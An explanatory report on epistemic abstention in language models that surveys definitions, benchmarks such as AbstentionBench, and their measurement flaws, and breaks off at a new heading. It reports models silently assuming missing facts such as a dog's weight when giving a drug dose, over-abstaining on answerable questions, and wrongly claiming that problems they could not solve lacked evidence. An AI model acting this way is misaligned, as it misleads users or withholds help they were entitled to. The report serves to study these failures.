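# Epistemic abstention in language models: declining to infer when the evidence is insufficient

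## Observations, hypotheses and unknowns

Epistemic abstention means withholding a definite answer because the available evidence does not settle the question. A pharmacist does this when they ask for a patient's weight before measuring out a drug. When a question gives a language model too little information, the model can point out what is missing, or it can assume a plausible value and answer as though the user had supplied it. The topic is related to research on hallucination, the usual term for fabricated statements in a model's output, and on refusals, where a model declines to answer because the answer could do harm.

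*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which presents a large collection of test questions for abstention, opens with the example of a dog owner asking how much prednisone, a steroid, to give the dog. The owner says the prescription is for 5 mg per kilogram of body weight but doesn't give the dog's weight.

The observations in this case are what the model has been told: the patient is a dog, the drug is prednisone, and the rate is 5 mg per kg. Observations can also come from a document, an image or the output of a tool. They can be false, so "5 mg per kg" is an observation even if the owner misread the label. An unknown is a quantity whose value the observations leave open. The weight is unknown, and so is the dose in mg, which is five times the weight in kg. It is also unclear whether 5 mg per kg is the amount for a whole day or a single administration, which is easier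 to overlook. A hypothesis is a claim that fits the observations without following from them, such as "the dog weighs 20 kg" or "the dose is 100 mg". Hypotheses do no harm if they are identified as hypotheses, but a reply of "100 mg" looks the same whether the owner gave the weight or the model assumed it.

### When the evidence settles a question

*S(E)* is the set of all situations compatible with the observations *E*. A question *Q* has an answer *Q(s)* in each situation *s*. The evidence is sufficient to answer *Q* when *Q(s)* is the same for every *s* in *S(E)*.

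Each weight the dog might have is a different situation, and the correct dose ranges from 50 mg at 10 kg to 200 mg at 40 kg, so the evidence is insufficient to determine it. If the owner instead asks whether 1,000 mg in one go would exceed the prescription, the same message is sufficient. That amount would suit a 200 kg dog, and no dog weighs that much, so the answer is yes in every remaining situation. Answerability therefore depends on the question and the evidence for it, not on the reply. If a model answers the first question with "100 mg" and the dog happens to weigh 20 kg, the reply is correct, but the question was still unanswerable from the evidence.

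Database theory has long used this definition because tables with blanks pose the same problem. Theorists treat such a table as a set of complete tables, called possible worlds, one for each way of filling in the blanks. *Uncertainty Annotated Databases* (2019) calls a row "certain" if it appears in all the worlds and "possible" if it appears in at least one. *The View-Update Problem for Indefinite Databases* (2012) defines a fact as true if it holds in every possible world, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. The doctoral thesis *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) considers a query's answer complete exactly when the certain answers and the possible answers are the same. These definitions assume that a missing entry is not evidence that a fact is false. Inferring that it is false requires a guarantee that the table lists everything, which the field calls the closed-world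 assumption.

For language models, the nearest counterpart is a definition in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which studies retrieval-augmented generation, where a search step gives the model documents before it answers. The paper defines the documents as sufficient if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in them. "Plausible" means that it could be an answer to the question, as a location could be for a birthplace. Read literally, this definition is too broad, because "100 mg" could be an answer to the dose question. The paper's examples are stricter and are a better guide. In one, the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born, but it becomes sufficient when the text adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

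Joren and colleagues also allow a context to count as sufficient when the answer it supports is wrong, because nobody has the true answer when a system is answering a live question. A usable test therefore has to work from the question and the documents alone. For example, a label with a misprinted dose and a correctly recorded weight are together enough to answer "what dose follows from this label?", but the resulting dose is wrong for the dog.

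### How much support is enough

Another example from Joren and colleagues shows the limits of the strict definition. The question is which country Ali lives in, and the context is "Ali lives in Paris". This is insufficient, since Paris could be in France or Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, they count it as sufficient, because it is "almost certain" that Ali lives in France.

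Almost. Ali could live in Texas and be spending a fortnight in France. Some situation with the other answer survives, so by the strict test the evidence still falls short, and yet hardly anyone would want a model to abstain here. A probabilistic version of the definition accommodates the case. The evidence is sufficient to degree *p* when a single answer accounts for at least *p* of the probability, given the observations:

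P(*Q(s)* = *a* | *E*) ≥ *p* for some answer *a*.

If the train journey puts 97 percent of the probability on France, the evidence passes at a threshold of 95 percent and fails at 99. (The figures are only for illustration.)

A model has to accept some uncertainty, because nearly every useful answer about the world goes further than the evidence for it. Inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones are inductive, and *The Problem of Induction* (Henderson) illustrates them with an example from David Hume. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished people, so they expect the next loaf to do the same, but there is no contradiction in a loaf that poisons the eater. Hume concluded that no argument from reason justifies the inference from past loaves to the next one. Philosophers have tried to answer him ever since, and one reply that Henderson describes argues only that the next loaf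 is very likely to nourish. Whether or not that reply succeeds, a model that abstained whenever it could conceive of a contrary situation could not recommend any food. It also could not calculate a medicine dose from a patient's stated weight, since bathroom scales can be wrong.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence alone cannot set the threshold for accepting a hypothesis. Because no hypothesis is ever completely verified, scientists must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his quality-control examples, people want a high degree of confirmation before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Similarly, if the owner's dog turns out to be an adult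 Labrador, 30 kg is a reasonable guess at her weight and good enough for choosing a dog bed, but a poor basis for a steroid dose. Under a scoring rule, the confidence at which answering and abstaining have equal expected scores rises with the penalty for a wrong answer.

The paper *Inductive Risk* lists several objections to Rudner's argument. In 1956, Jeffrey denied that scientists accept or reject hypotheses at all. On his view, they should report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Other critics agree that scientists accept hypotheses but let them attach qualifications, such as a condition under which the hypothesis holds. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's objection. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.8 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, which also requires a value judgement.

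He is right that some judgement always remains. But the critics' advice is more useful for a model answering a stranger, because the stranger usually knows far more about the stakes than the model can tell from the prompt. A reply that states its condition or probability lets the person with the dog set the threshold.

### Between a point answer and silence

Abstention is easy to picture as a bare "I don't know". The owner of the dog deserves better, and several better replies are available.

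When a value is missing, a model can give a conditional answer. If a drug's dose is 5 mg per kilogram and the patient's weight is unknown, the model can say that she needs 50 mg if she weighs 10 kg and 100 mg if she weighs 20 kg, with 5 mg for each kilogram in general. This answer includes everything the observations support and assumes nothing about her weight. *Querying Incomplete Numerical Data* (2022) describes a formal version for databases, which pairs each possible result of a query with the condition under which it is valid. For example, suppose a query selects entries above a limit from a table with a single entry, whose number is missing. The result is an empty table if the number is below the limit, and a table with that entry if it is above.

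When only a few hypotheses remain, the model can list them, as in "Ali lives in France or the United States." It can also ask for the missing fact, and in the dog's case one short question resolves the matter. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention in language models, describes abstention as a step towards acquiring further information, not as the end of a conversation.

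And there is the range. Suppose a researcher puts a yes-or-no question to 100 people. Eighty reply, and 60 of them say yes. What share of the 100 would say yes? If all 20 silent people would say no, the share is 60 percent. If all 20 would say yes, it is 80 percent. Anything in between is possible and nothing outside is, so the evidence supports the statement "between 60 and 80 percent" and no single figure. In general, with *m* for the share of yes among those who reply and *r* for the response rate, the range runs

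from *m* × *r* to *m* × *r* + (1 − *r*).

Here *m* is 0.75 and *r* is 0.8, so the range runs from 0.6 to 0.8. Its width is always 1 − *r*, the share of people who did not reply, so a survey of 10,000 people with the same *m* and *r* would also give 60 to 80 percent. The range shows that a majority favoured yes, whatever the missing replies would have been, but it does not show whether more than 70 percent did.

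The formula comes from work by the econometrician Charles Manski. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) applies that work to the question of whether AI systems can cope with missing data. Most researchers, instead of reporting such a range, assume that the data are missing at random, meaning that the people who did not reply resemble those who did. This reduces the range to a single figure, 75 percent. A weaker assumption only narrows the range. If the share of yes among the 20 who did not reply is within ten percentage points of the 75 percent among the others, then between 13 and 17 of them would say yes, and the overall share is between 73 and 77 percent.

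Under Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, stronger assumptions yield "stronger but less credible conclusions". Each step from 60–80 to 73–77 to 75 narrowed the range by adding an assumption about the silent 20 that may be false, without any new information about them.

Dominitz and Manski examine a May 2024 poll in which 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of the people approached had responded. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, his support lay between 0.7 and 99.4 percent. It was 54.4 percent only if they were assumed to be missing at random. Dominitz and Manski consider that assumption not credible, and call conclusions that rest on such assumptions "incredible certitude".

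Dominitz and Manski object equally to the opposite fault. They use the word "nihilist" for a decision maker who treats every logical possibility as open and so discards credible information. The same risk arises with *S(E)*, the set of compatible situations, because somebody has to decide what to include. A guess about the dog's weight is treated as knowledge if the set is too small. If it is too large, with room for dogs of 200 kg, the model withholds even the answer that 1,000 mg is too much. Withholding an answer that the evidence supports is usually called over-abstention. No formula determines which situations to include. Dominitz and Manski concede that "credible" and "realistic" have no agreed definition, and they recommend trying assumptions of different strength to see how much each one adds to what can be concluded.

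They also doubt that AI, as developers now build it, will do better than people at this. As far as they could find, published machine-learning research fills in missing values by assuming the data are missing at random, and never reports a range based on weaker assumptions. They base this on reading that literature and did not test how a chatbot replies to a question with missing information.

This report counts a conditional answer, a list or a range as abstention when the model gives it instead of the definite answer that the question called for. Kirichenko and colleagues use a similar definition, which covers replies that express uncertainty, point out the unanswerable part of a prompt or answer only certain aspects of it. Wen and colleagues treat abstention as a matter of degree. Their "partial abstention" includes replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer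 might be...", which are less appealing because they still give a guess.

### Reasons to abstain

A question can be unanswerable for reasons other than a missing weight. Kirichenko and colleagues sort the questions in their collection into six categories, and the dog's owner could ask questions in all of them.

| Reason to abstain | A question from the owner | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified context | How much prednisone should I give her? | Her weight |
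| Underspecified intent | How much is it? | Whether the owner means the dose or the price |
| False premise | How soon will this antibiotic clear her infection? | A correction: prednisone is a steroid |
| Stale information | Has the maker recalled any batches this month? | A current source |
| Answer unknown | What will vets prescribe instead in 2050? | Nothing that anyone has today |
| Subjective matter | Is a longer life worth the side effects to her? | The owner's own judgement |

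An underspecified question becomes answerable once someone supplies the missing information, but more detail would not help with the question about treatments in 2050. When context is underspecified, a fact needed for the answer is missing; when intent is underspecified, it is unclear what is being asked. In the dose question, the owner's meaning is plain but a fact about the dog is missing. In "How much is it?", the facts may all be there, but the question is incomplete. Kirichenko and colleagues say that their categories overlap and do not cover the whole field.

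Wen and colleagues add conflict between sources as a reason to abstain. In their example, a model has to name the team with the most football World Cup wins, and the context says both that Brazil holds the record and that Germany is the most successful team. If both statements have to hold, no situation is compatible with them. An empty set of situations trivially agrees on every answer, so the definition of sufficient evidence is met for any answer. The sensible repair is to record the observation as "this source asserts that Brazil has won most often", which can be true even if Brazil has not. The set then includes situations in which Brazil has won most often and situations in which it has not, and the reader has to weigh the sources.

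*Know Your Limits* arranges all such reasons in a single framework, with three scores between 0 and 1 for a query *x* and a draft response *y*. The score *a(x)* measures how far the query is answerable. The score *c(x, y)* is the model's confidence in its response. The score *h* measures how well the query, and then the response, agree with human values. The output *r(x, y)* is the degree of abstention:

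- *r* = 1, full abstention, if any of the three scores is 0
- *r* = 0, a full answer, if all three scores are 1
- *r* = *M(a, c, h)* in all other cases

Wen and colleagues leave the function *M* to the system's designer, who might choose a weighted average or a set of thresholds. Almost every real question falls under the third line, so the difficult part remains unspecified. The framework is useful mainly for the distinctions it draws.

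The score *a* concerns gaps in the evidence, and *c* concerns gaps in what the model retained from training. Either kind of gap can occur without the other. Wen and colleagues' example of a memory gap is the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief. The answer is well documented, but a model whose training text rarely mentioned him may still get it wrong. A search would supply the missing information. No search will find the weight of a particular dog, so the owner has to provide it. A model can still produce "100 mg" with high confidence for a dog it has no information about, and a system that abstains only when confidence is low will miss the case. Wen and colleagues also say that it is hard to tell from a model's confidence whether a query is answerable at all.

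Memory also complicates experiments on abstention. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, correctly answered between 35 and 62 percent of questions whose documents were insufficient. A later study of automated fact-checking, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), attributes this to memory, and so does not count a verdict given without evidence as a clear error. Memory surely explains many of the correct answers, but not all of them, because Joren and colleagues still found some after removing the questions that the models could answer without any documents. Models can evidently also reach a correct answer by combining partial information with a lucky guess.

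The score *h* measures something other than epistemic abstention. A model that refuses to help with a crime may have enough evidence to answer but decline because the answer would do harm. Kirichenko and colleagues treat such refusals separately, along with those based on policy or copyright. The wording of a response often doesn't show which kind it is, since a model can say "I can't answer that" both when a weight needed for the answer is missing and when a recipe is forbidden. The two frameworks also classify opinions differently. Wen and colleagues place requests for the model's personal view under human values, while *AbstentionBench* includes subjective questions among its six reasons for abstaining.

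### How a model produces an answer

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In the typical sequence that Kirichenko and colleagues describe, they then fine-tune it to follow instructions, adjust it towards responses that people prefer and, more recently, reward it for correct answers that a program can verify. Evidence in the prompt affects the probabilities at every step, but the basic generation procedure has no separate step that checks the finished sentence against that evidence. If a question asks for a dog's dose in milligrams, a number followed by "mg" is a likely continuation whether or not the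 prompt gives the dog's weight. The grammar and confident tone are the same either way, so they are no evidence that the weight was known.

Training may push models further towards answering. *Twin Worlds* (2026) points to developers' emphasis on benchmark scores over recognition of a model's limits. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with images and video, hypothesizes that models treat a question as a demand for an answer rather than a prompt to check whether the evidence is sufficient.

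The choice between answering and abstaining can occur at the first token. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) bases its analysis on this idea. Its researchers collected the openings of deferring replies from ten models, had human annotators classify them, and identified 17 tokens that begin an abstention, including "Insufficient", "Unknown" and "Unsure". Any other opening counts as a commitment to answer. This makes the choice easy to measure but misclassifies some replies. For example, if the question is about a dog's dose, the reply "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs" counts as a commitment because it opens with a number, although it assumes nothing about the dog.

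## How abstention is measured

Researchers usually measure abstention with pairs of questions. They take an answerable question, remove a fact that the answer depends on, and give the model both versions. In a pair built from the prednisone question, the complete version would give the dog's weight as 20 kg, and the correct reply would be 100 mg. The incomplete version would omit only the weight, and a model would pass it by abstaining in any form, such as asking for the weight.

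The complete version is needed to check whether a model abstains because information is missing, even though any current model can multiply 5 by 20. A model that replied "I can't tell" to everything would get full marks on the incomplete questions. Another model might decline every question about drug doses because its developers trained it to be cautious about medicine. Its refusal of the incomplete version would look like epistemic abstention, and only its refusal of the complete version would show that the missing weight was not the reason.

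The ranking of two models can also reverse depending on whether they are scored on holding back or on acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests 17 models as agents, which carry out tasks as well as reply. Each task has one version where the agent should act and another where it should hold back. Claude Opus 4.7 held back on 79.0 percent of the tasks that called for it, compared with 65.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the tasks that called for action, Gemini led by 90.4 percent to 76.1. The two models got both versions right in nearly the same share of pairs, 59.4 percent for Gemini and 59.1 percent for Opus. Gemini 3 Flash acted correctly more often than either of them (91.7 percent), but it held back on only 44.0 percent of the tasks where it should have, and got 40.1 percent of pairs right.

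Tests differ in how they pair items that a model should answer with items on which it should abstain. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, use pairs from QuestBench, whose makers removed a single variable from grade-school maths problems. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) keeps the question the same and changes the answer choices. Each item offers several answers and an option to abstain. One version includes the correct answer, and the other replaces it with a wrong one. Abstaining in the first version is a "false abstention", and choosing a wrong answer in the second is a "false commitment". This design tests something slightly different, because the question still has an answer in the research paper it came from. To abstain correctly, a model must reject all the listed answers,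 which it may do by recalling the real one rather than by detecting a gap in the evidence.

### Recall, precision and over-abstention

Suppose a test has 50 complete and 50 incomplete questions, and a model responds like this:

| | Withholds an answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 incomplete questions | 40 | 10 |
| 50 complete questions | 10 | 40 |

Abstention recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, here 40/50 = 0.80. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that the questions called for, here 40/(40 + 10) = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

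F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is also 0.80 here. It stays close to the lower of the two, so high recall can't fully make up for poor precision. The over-abstention rate is the share of complete questions on which the model withholds an answer, here 10/50 = 0.20.

On a balanced test, a model that always withholds has a recall of 1.0, a precision of 50/100 = 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. That F1 is high for a strategy that ignores the questions, so any score near 0.67 on such a test is suspect. The strategy is easy to detect from its over-abstention rate, which is 1.0.

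Precision and F1 also depend on how many of the questions are incomplete. Suppose the model in the table still abstains on 80 percent of incomplete questions and 20 percent of complete ones, but only 100 of 1,000 questions are incomplete. It abstains correctly 80 times and needlessly 180 times, so its precision falls from 0.80 to 0.31. Recall and the over-abstention rate don't change, so they transfer better from a test to a product whose users mostly ask complete questions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports abstention and over-abstention rates for this kind of test, on 128 pairs for each reason to abstain that it studies.

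None of these measures records whether the 40 answers to complete questions were correct. A model could multiply 5 by 20 and get 110 without lowering its score. Most studies report accuracy separately for that reason.

### AbstentionBench

The most widely used collection is *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues. They searched for papers on abstention and uncertainty in language models, followed the links in 183 of them and shortlisted 82 datasets. After reviewing each one, they kept 17 and made three more from existing maths and science tests. The 20 datasets contain over 35,000 questions, grouped under the six reasons to abstain described earlier.

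The benchmark's questions come from varied datasets. For MediQ, a medical dataset, Kirichenko and colleagues removed everything about the patient and kept the multiple-choice question. SQuAD 2.0 contributes questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, such as what a university holds every February when the passage lists events in January and May. FreshQA has questions about current affairs and comes in dated editions. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled a question as stale if its answer changed between the October and December 2024 editions, after the models' training data ended. Every dataset also includes questions that the model should answer. Thirteen of the benchmark's 31 subsets concern underspecified context, so a plain average over subsets gives that category more weight than, say, false premises.

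Because there are too many free-text replies to grade by hand, Kirichenko and colleagues use an automatic judge, a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) that reads a question and a reply and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the reply abstains. They labelled 300 replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, then used half to refine the judge and half to test it. On the test half, the judge agreed with their labels 88 percent of the time.

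They then ran 20 models, and the size of the model made almost no difference to recall. Three versions of Llama 3.1 show this best, because they belong to one family:

| Model | Average recall | Average accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The number before the B in a model's name is its count of parameters, the model's adjustable internal numbers, in billions. A fiftyfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by four points and recall by two. Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model, had the best average recall (0.71), ahead of GPT-4o (0.69), Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.67) and o1 (0.66). Two reasoning models had the lowest average recall, excluding base models and partly trained checkpoints.

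The differences between datasets were far larger. Recall was nearly perfect on a set of questions about future events or unsolved problems, and close to zero for some models on MediQ. Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 0.95 on stale questions, 0.79 on unknown answers and 0.53 on false premises. An average of 0.66 therefore predicts little about how a model will handle any particular kind of question.

Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall because they found precision close to 1 for most models on most datasets, which would mean that over-abstention was rare. An independent rerun by the maintainers of Inspect Evals, a public library of evaluation code hosted by the UK government, casts doubt on this. They ran the library's version of the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 100 questions per dataset, and got a similar recall, 0.657, but a precision of only 0.542 and an F1 of 0.594. *Training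 Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a sample of the benchmark in which 44.7 percent of the questions were unanswerable. If the rerun had a similar mix, a model that always abstained would have had an F1 of 0.62, slightly better than Llama's. The maintainers don't explain the gap in precision. Until it is explained, high recall on this benchmark is weak evidence of good judgement unless the over-abstention rate is also reported.

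### Results for newer models

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, o1 and the Llama 3 series, so the 2025 scores describe the benchmark better than they describe current systems. In *TIAR* (May 2026), Pan, Zhao and colleagues compared their own method with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 on parts of *AbstentionBench*. The recall figures below, in percent, are for that comparison and come from Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* and its pages for FreshQA, QAQA, BBQ and BB Known Unknowns.

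| Dataset | What is wrong with the question | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP | Maths problem lacks a condition | 67.9 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| FreshQA | Answer has changed since training | 35.7 | 73.2 | 19.6 |
| QAQA | Rests on a false assumption | 59.3 | 55.6 | 66.7 |
| BBQ | Context is ambiguous | 84.3 | 100 | 96.1 |
| BB Known Unknowns | Nobody knows the answer | 95.7 | 100 | 82.6 |

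As in 2025, the models recognise unknowable questions more reliably than false assumptions or missing conditions. Each of the three models leads on at least one dataset. On the maths problems their precision was 100 percent, meaning they never abstained on a complete problem, but they abstained on only about two thirds of the incomplete ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model from 2024, abstained on 56.6 percent of the incomplete problems in the same dataset in the Inspect Evals rerun.

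The samples are small. The UMWP figures all fit a total of 53 problems. A recall of 67.9 percent is 36 out of 53, and 62.3 percent is 33 out of 53, so GPT-5.2's lead would be just three problems. By the same arithmetic, the other rows have between 23 and 56 questions each. Small samples from this benchmark can mislead badly. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's recall on stale questions was 0.95 on the full set and 0.74 on the 100-question version.

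The labels behind the FreshQA row may also be out of date. If Pan and colleagues kept the original labels, a question counts as stale because its answer changed in late 2024. A model trained on data from 2025 may know the new answer, and should then give it. Gemini 3's 19.6 percent could reflect a failure to abstain or outdated labels. Other benchmarks of current events will age in the same way. The models Pan and colleagues tested are also no longer the latest, since *AgentAbstain* tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

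### What the judge counts as abstention

The judge's accuracy of 88 percent means that about one verdict in eight is wrong. Its errors lean toward missed abstentions. It recognised 83 percent of the replies that people had labelled as abstentions, so it could understate the recall of a model whose abstentions take an unusual form. Larger judges didn't solve this. When GPT-4o called a reply an abstention, it was right 96 percent of the time, but it recognised only 77 percent of abstentions. Pan and colleagues, who use the same small judge as Kirichenko and colleagues, report its agreement with human labels as 82.3 percent instead of 88.

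A less obvious problem is that the judge's instructions include, along with the question and the reply, the correct label, which indicates whether the model should have abstained. The instructions warn that labels can be wrong and tell the judge not to rely on them much. Even so, a judge that followed the label when in doubt would score unclear replies as abstentions on incomplete questions and as answers on complete ones, which would make both recall and precision too high. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) adapts these instructions but keeps the label. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* uses a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, with the original instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues release scores for each model and dataset but not the verdict on each reply, so outsiders would have to run the models again to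 find out how much this matters.

No judge is needed if the model abstains in fixed words. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* trains a model to put "I don't know" in a box at the end of its reply, and a program looks for that exact text. This avoids the judge's errors but works only for models trained this way.

Even a judge that makes no mistakes needs a rule for borderline replies, and the hardest case is a model that states an assumption and then answers. "Assuming she weighs 20 kg, give her 100 mg" is worded as a conditional answer, but it effectively recommends a dose, and a pet owner in a hurry may read only the end. Kirichenko and colleagues tell their judge that a single answer without any disclaimer is not an abstention, which suggests that stating an assumption could be enough for a reply to count as one. A program that searches for "I don't know" would classify the same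 reply as an answer.

This choice can affect scores more than any difference between models. Suppose a model is given 50 incomplete questions. It asks for the missing fact 20 times, states an assumption and proceeds 20 times, and silently guesses 10 times. Its recall is 0.80 if stated assumptions count as abstentions and 0.40 if they don't. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) coded the replies of an open model called RL-Zero General in two ways. A grader model classified 20 percent of them as abstentions, but only 1 percent met a rule that required the model to declare its abstention.

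Replies that state an assumption and then answer should probably have their own category. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap* comes close to this by scoring separately whether each reply notices the missing condition and whether it abstains. A reply that mentions the unknown weight and then assumes 20 kg can pass on noticing and fail on abstaining.

### Badly made questions

Deleting information to make a question unanswerable can leave a gap that is too obvious. Kirichenko and colleagues made their three maths and science datasets by cutting everything before the final question. One biology item became "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?", followed by four pairs of places in a cell. A person would see at a glance that the start is missing. Real users are more likely to write a sensible paragraph and forget one number, which is harder to spot.

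Scores on the two kinds of deletion differ. In the Inspect Evals rerun, Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 0.911 on grade-school problems cut down to their final question, but 0.566 on UMWP, a set of maths word problems altered to be unanswerable. But crude deletion isn't always easy to detect. Recall on the cut-down science questions was only 0.575, perhaps because the answer options prompt the model to choose one. The datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the deletion. A model can also recognise an unanswerable question by its odd wording, without reasoning about what is missing.

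A deletion can also remove too little. Kirichenko and colleagues considered a set of web-search questions paired with passages that lacked the answer, but rejected it because many of the questions could be answered without any passage. Similarly, when a test is built from a public dataset, a model that saw the original problem during training could recall the deleted number.

Researchers can check the items by testing whether people can tell the answerable and unanswerable versions apart. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose 24 questions, half of them unanswerable, and screened them for naturalness. They recruited 126 people online and analysed data from the 83 who passed an attention check. Participants saw examples of both kinds and then marked each question "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable". They recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, but they were better at recognising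 answerable ones, especially in maths. Seven open reasoning models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters were worse at abstaining than these participants, even when the prompt warned that information might be missing. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, who only had to pick a label while the models had to write a reply. The participants' errors suggest that a recall of 1.0 is too strict a standard for some of these questions.

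*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* points out that *AbstentionBench* classes questions only as answerable or unanswerable, with no category for questions that have an answer beyond the model's ability. If a model says "I don't know" to a very hard but complete maths problem, the benchmark counts this as over-abstention, even though most users would prefer that reply to a wrong proof.

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) provides evidence that models that over-abstain don't mainly withhold answers they would have got wrong. The researchers asked 13 models questions about radiology reports, then repeated the questions after adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt. This led to 272 new abstentions on answerable questions. The models' earlier answers to those questions had scored 0.70 on average against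 the reference answers, where 1 is a perfect match, and three-quarters of them had scored at least 0.5. For the questions that the models continued to answer, the average was 0.75. The example made the models abstain more without making them noticeably better at choosing which answers to withhold.

### Offering an "Unknown" option

Many tests have the model pick from a list that includes "Unknown" instead of answering in free text. This makes grading trivial, but the option itself changes what models do. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, and a 2026 revision reports results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. They used 1,000 logic problems from two datasets. Each problem gives premises that settle whether a stated conclusion is true or false.

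Ling and colleagues tested models on problems that all had a "True" or "False" answer, so "Unknown" was never correct. When "True" and "False" were the only options, the models were right 79 percent of the time. When the researchers added "Unknown", the models chose it for 34.5 percent of the problems and accuracy fell by about 20 points. The worst case was GPT-5.4-nano on the harder dataset, which chose "Unknown" 69 percent of the time and fell from 62 to 23 percent correct.

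Ling and colleagues then took the problems on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and ran them again without that option. The models got about 66 percent right, where guessing would get 50 percent. Accuracy for individual models and datasets ranged from 52.5 to 83.4 percent. In a separate run, they asked the models whether they had abstained because they could not solve the problem or because it was objectively unanswerable. The answer was that the problem was unanswerable in at least 94.6 percent of cases.

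Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could solve most of these problems and abstained anyway. Their own arithmetic supports a weaker claim. Let *a* be the share of these problems that a model can really solve, and suppose that it guesses on the rest and is right half the time. Then

0.66 = *a* + (1 − *a*)/2, which gives *a* = 0.32.

So the models could solve about a third of the problems, and roughly half of the correct answers in the rerun were lucky guesses. For the other two-thirds, "Unknown" was a fair answer because the models couldn't solve the problems, even though the premises determined the answer. The explanation was wrong in every case because it presented the models' own limits as missing evidence. A user who believed it would search for information that the premises already contained.

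The wording of the option hardly affects how often models choose it. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the nonsense word almost as often, and one wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues take this as a sign that training has taught models the outward pattern of abstention. The choice may also be a sensible guess about what a third option means when the other two are "True" and "False". Either way, the models didn't choose it indiscriminately, since they picked "Unknown" 85 percent of the time on a further set of problems whose premises left the conclusion open.

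The effect nearly disappeared on ordinary four-choice exam questions, where adding "Unknown" cut accuracy by about one point. It was also much weaker in the larger Gemma 4 models than in the smaller ones. Tests differ in whether they offer an option to abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* keeps one in both versions of every item. *Abstain-R1* (2026) deletes "I don't know" from the choices in an existing test, on the grounds that an unanswerable question with that option has a correct answer on the list. A model only has to select abstention in the first test but has to volunteer it in the second, so their recall figures are not comparable.

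## Whether models separate facts from hypotheses and unknowns

A reply of "I can't tell" shows that a model withheld an answer, but not that it recognised which claims the evidence settles. Researchers can test this directly by giving the model some material and a statement, and asking it to label the statement "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For example, the material might be: "A vet weighed Bella on Monday and prescribed prednisone. Her owner collected the tablets on Tuesday."

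| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| Someone has weighed Bella. | Supported |
| Bella has never seen a vet. | Refuted |
| Bella took her first tablet on Tuesday. | Not enough information |

As with facts in an incomplete database, a statement is supported if it holds in every situation compatible with the passage, refuted if it holds in none, and labelled "not enough information" otherwise. The last label covers statements as different as "Bella took her first tablet on Tuesday", which may well be true, and "Bella is brown", which nothing in the passage bears on.

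The format closely resembles natural language inference, an older research task in which a system labels the relation between a premise and a hypothesis as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* that "entailment" in this field usually means that the hypothesis is most likely true, not that it follows logically. An annotator using that standard could reasonably label the tablet statement as entailed. Annotators also disagree about many items in the popular datasets, and carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement. A model trained on such labels may therefore learn to treat a statement as supported when it is only likely.

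### "May" and "has to"

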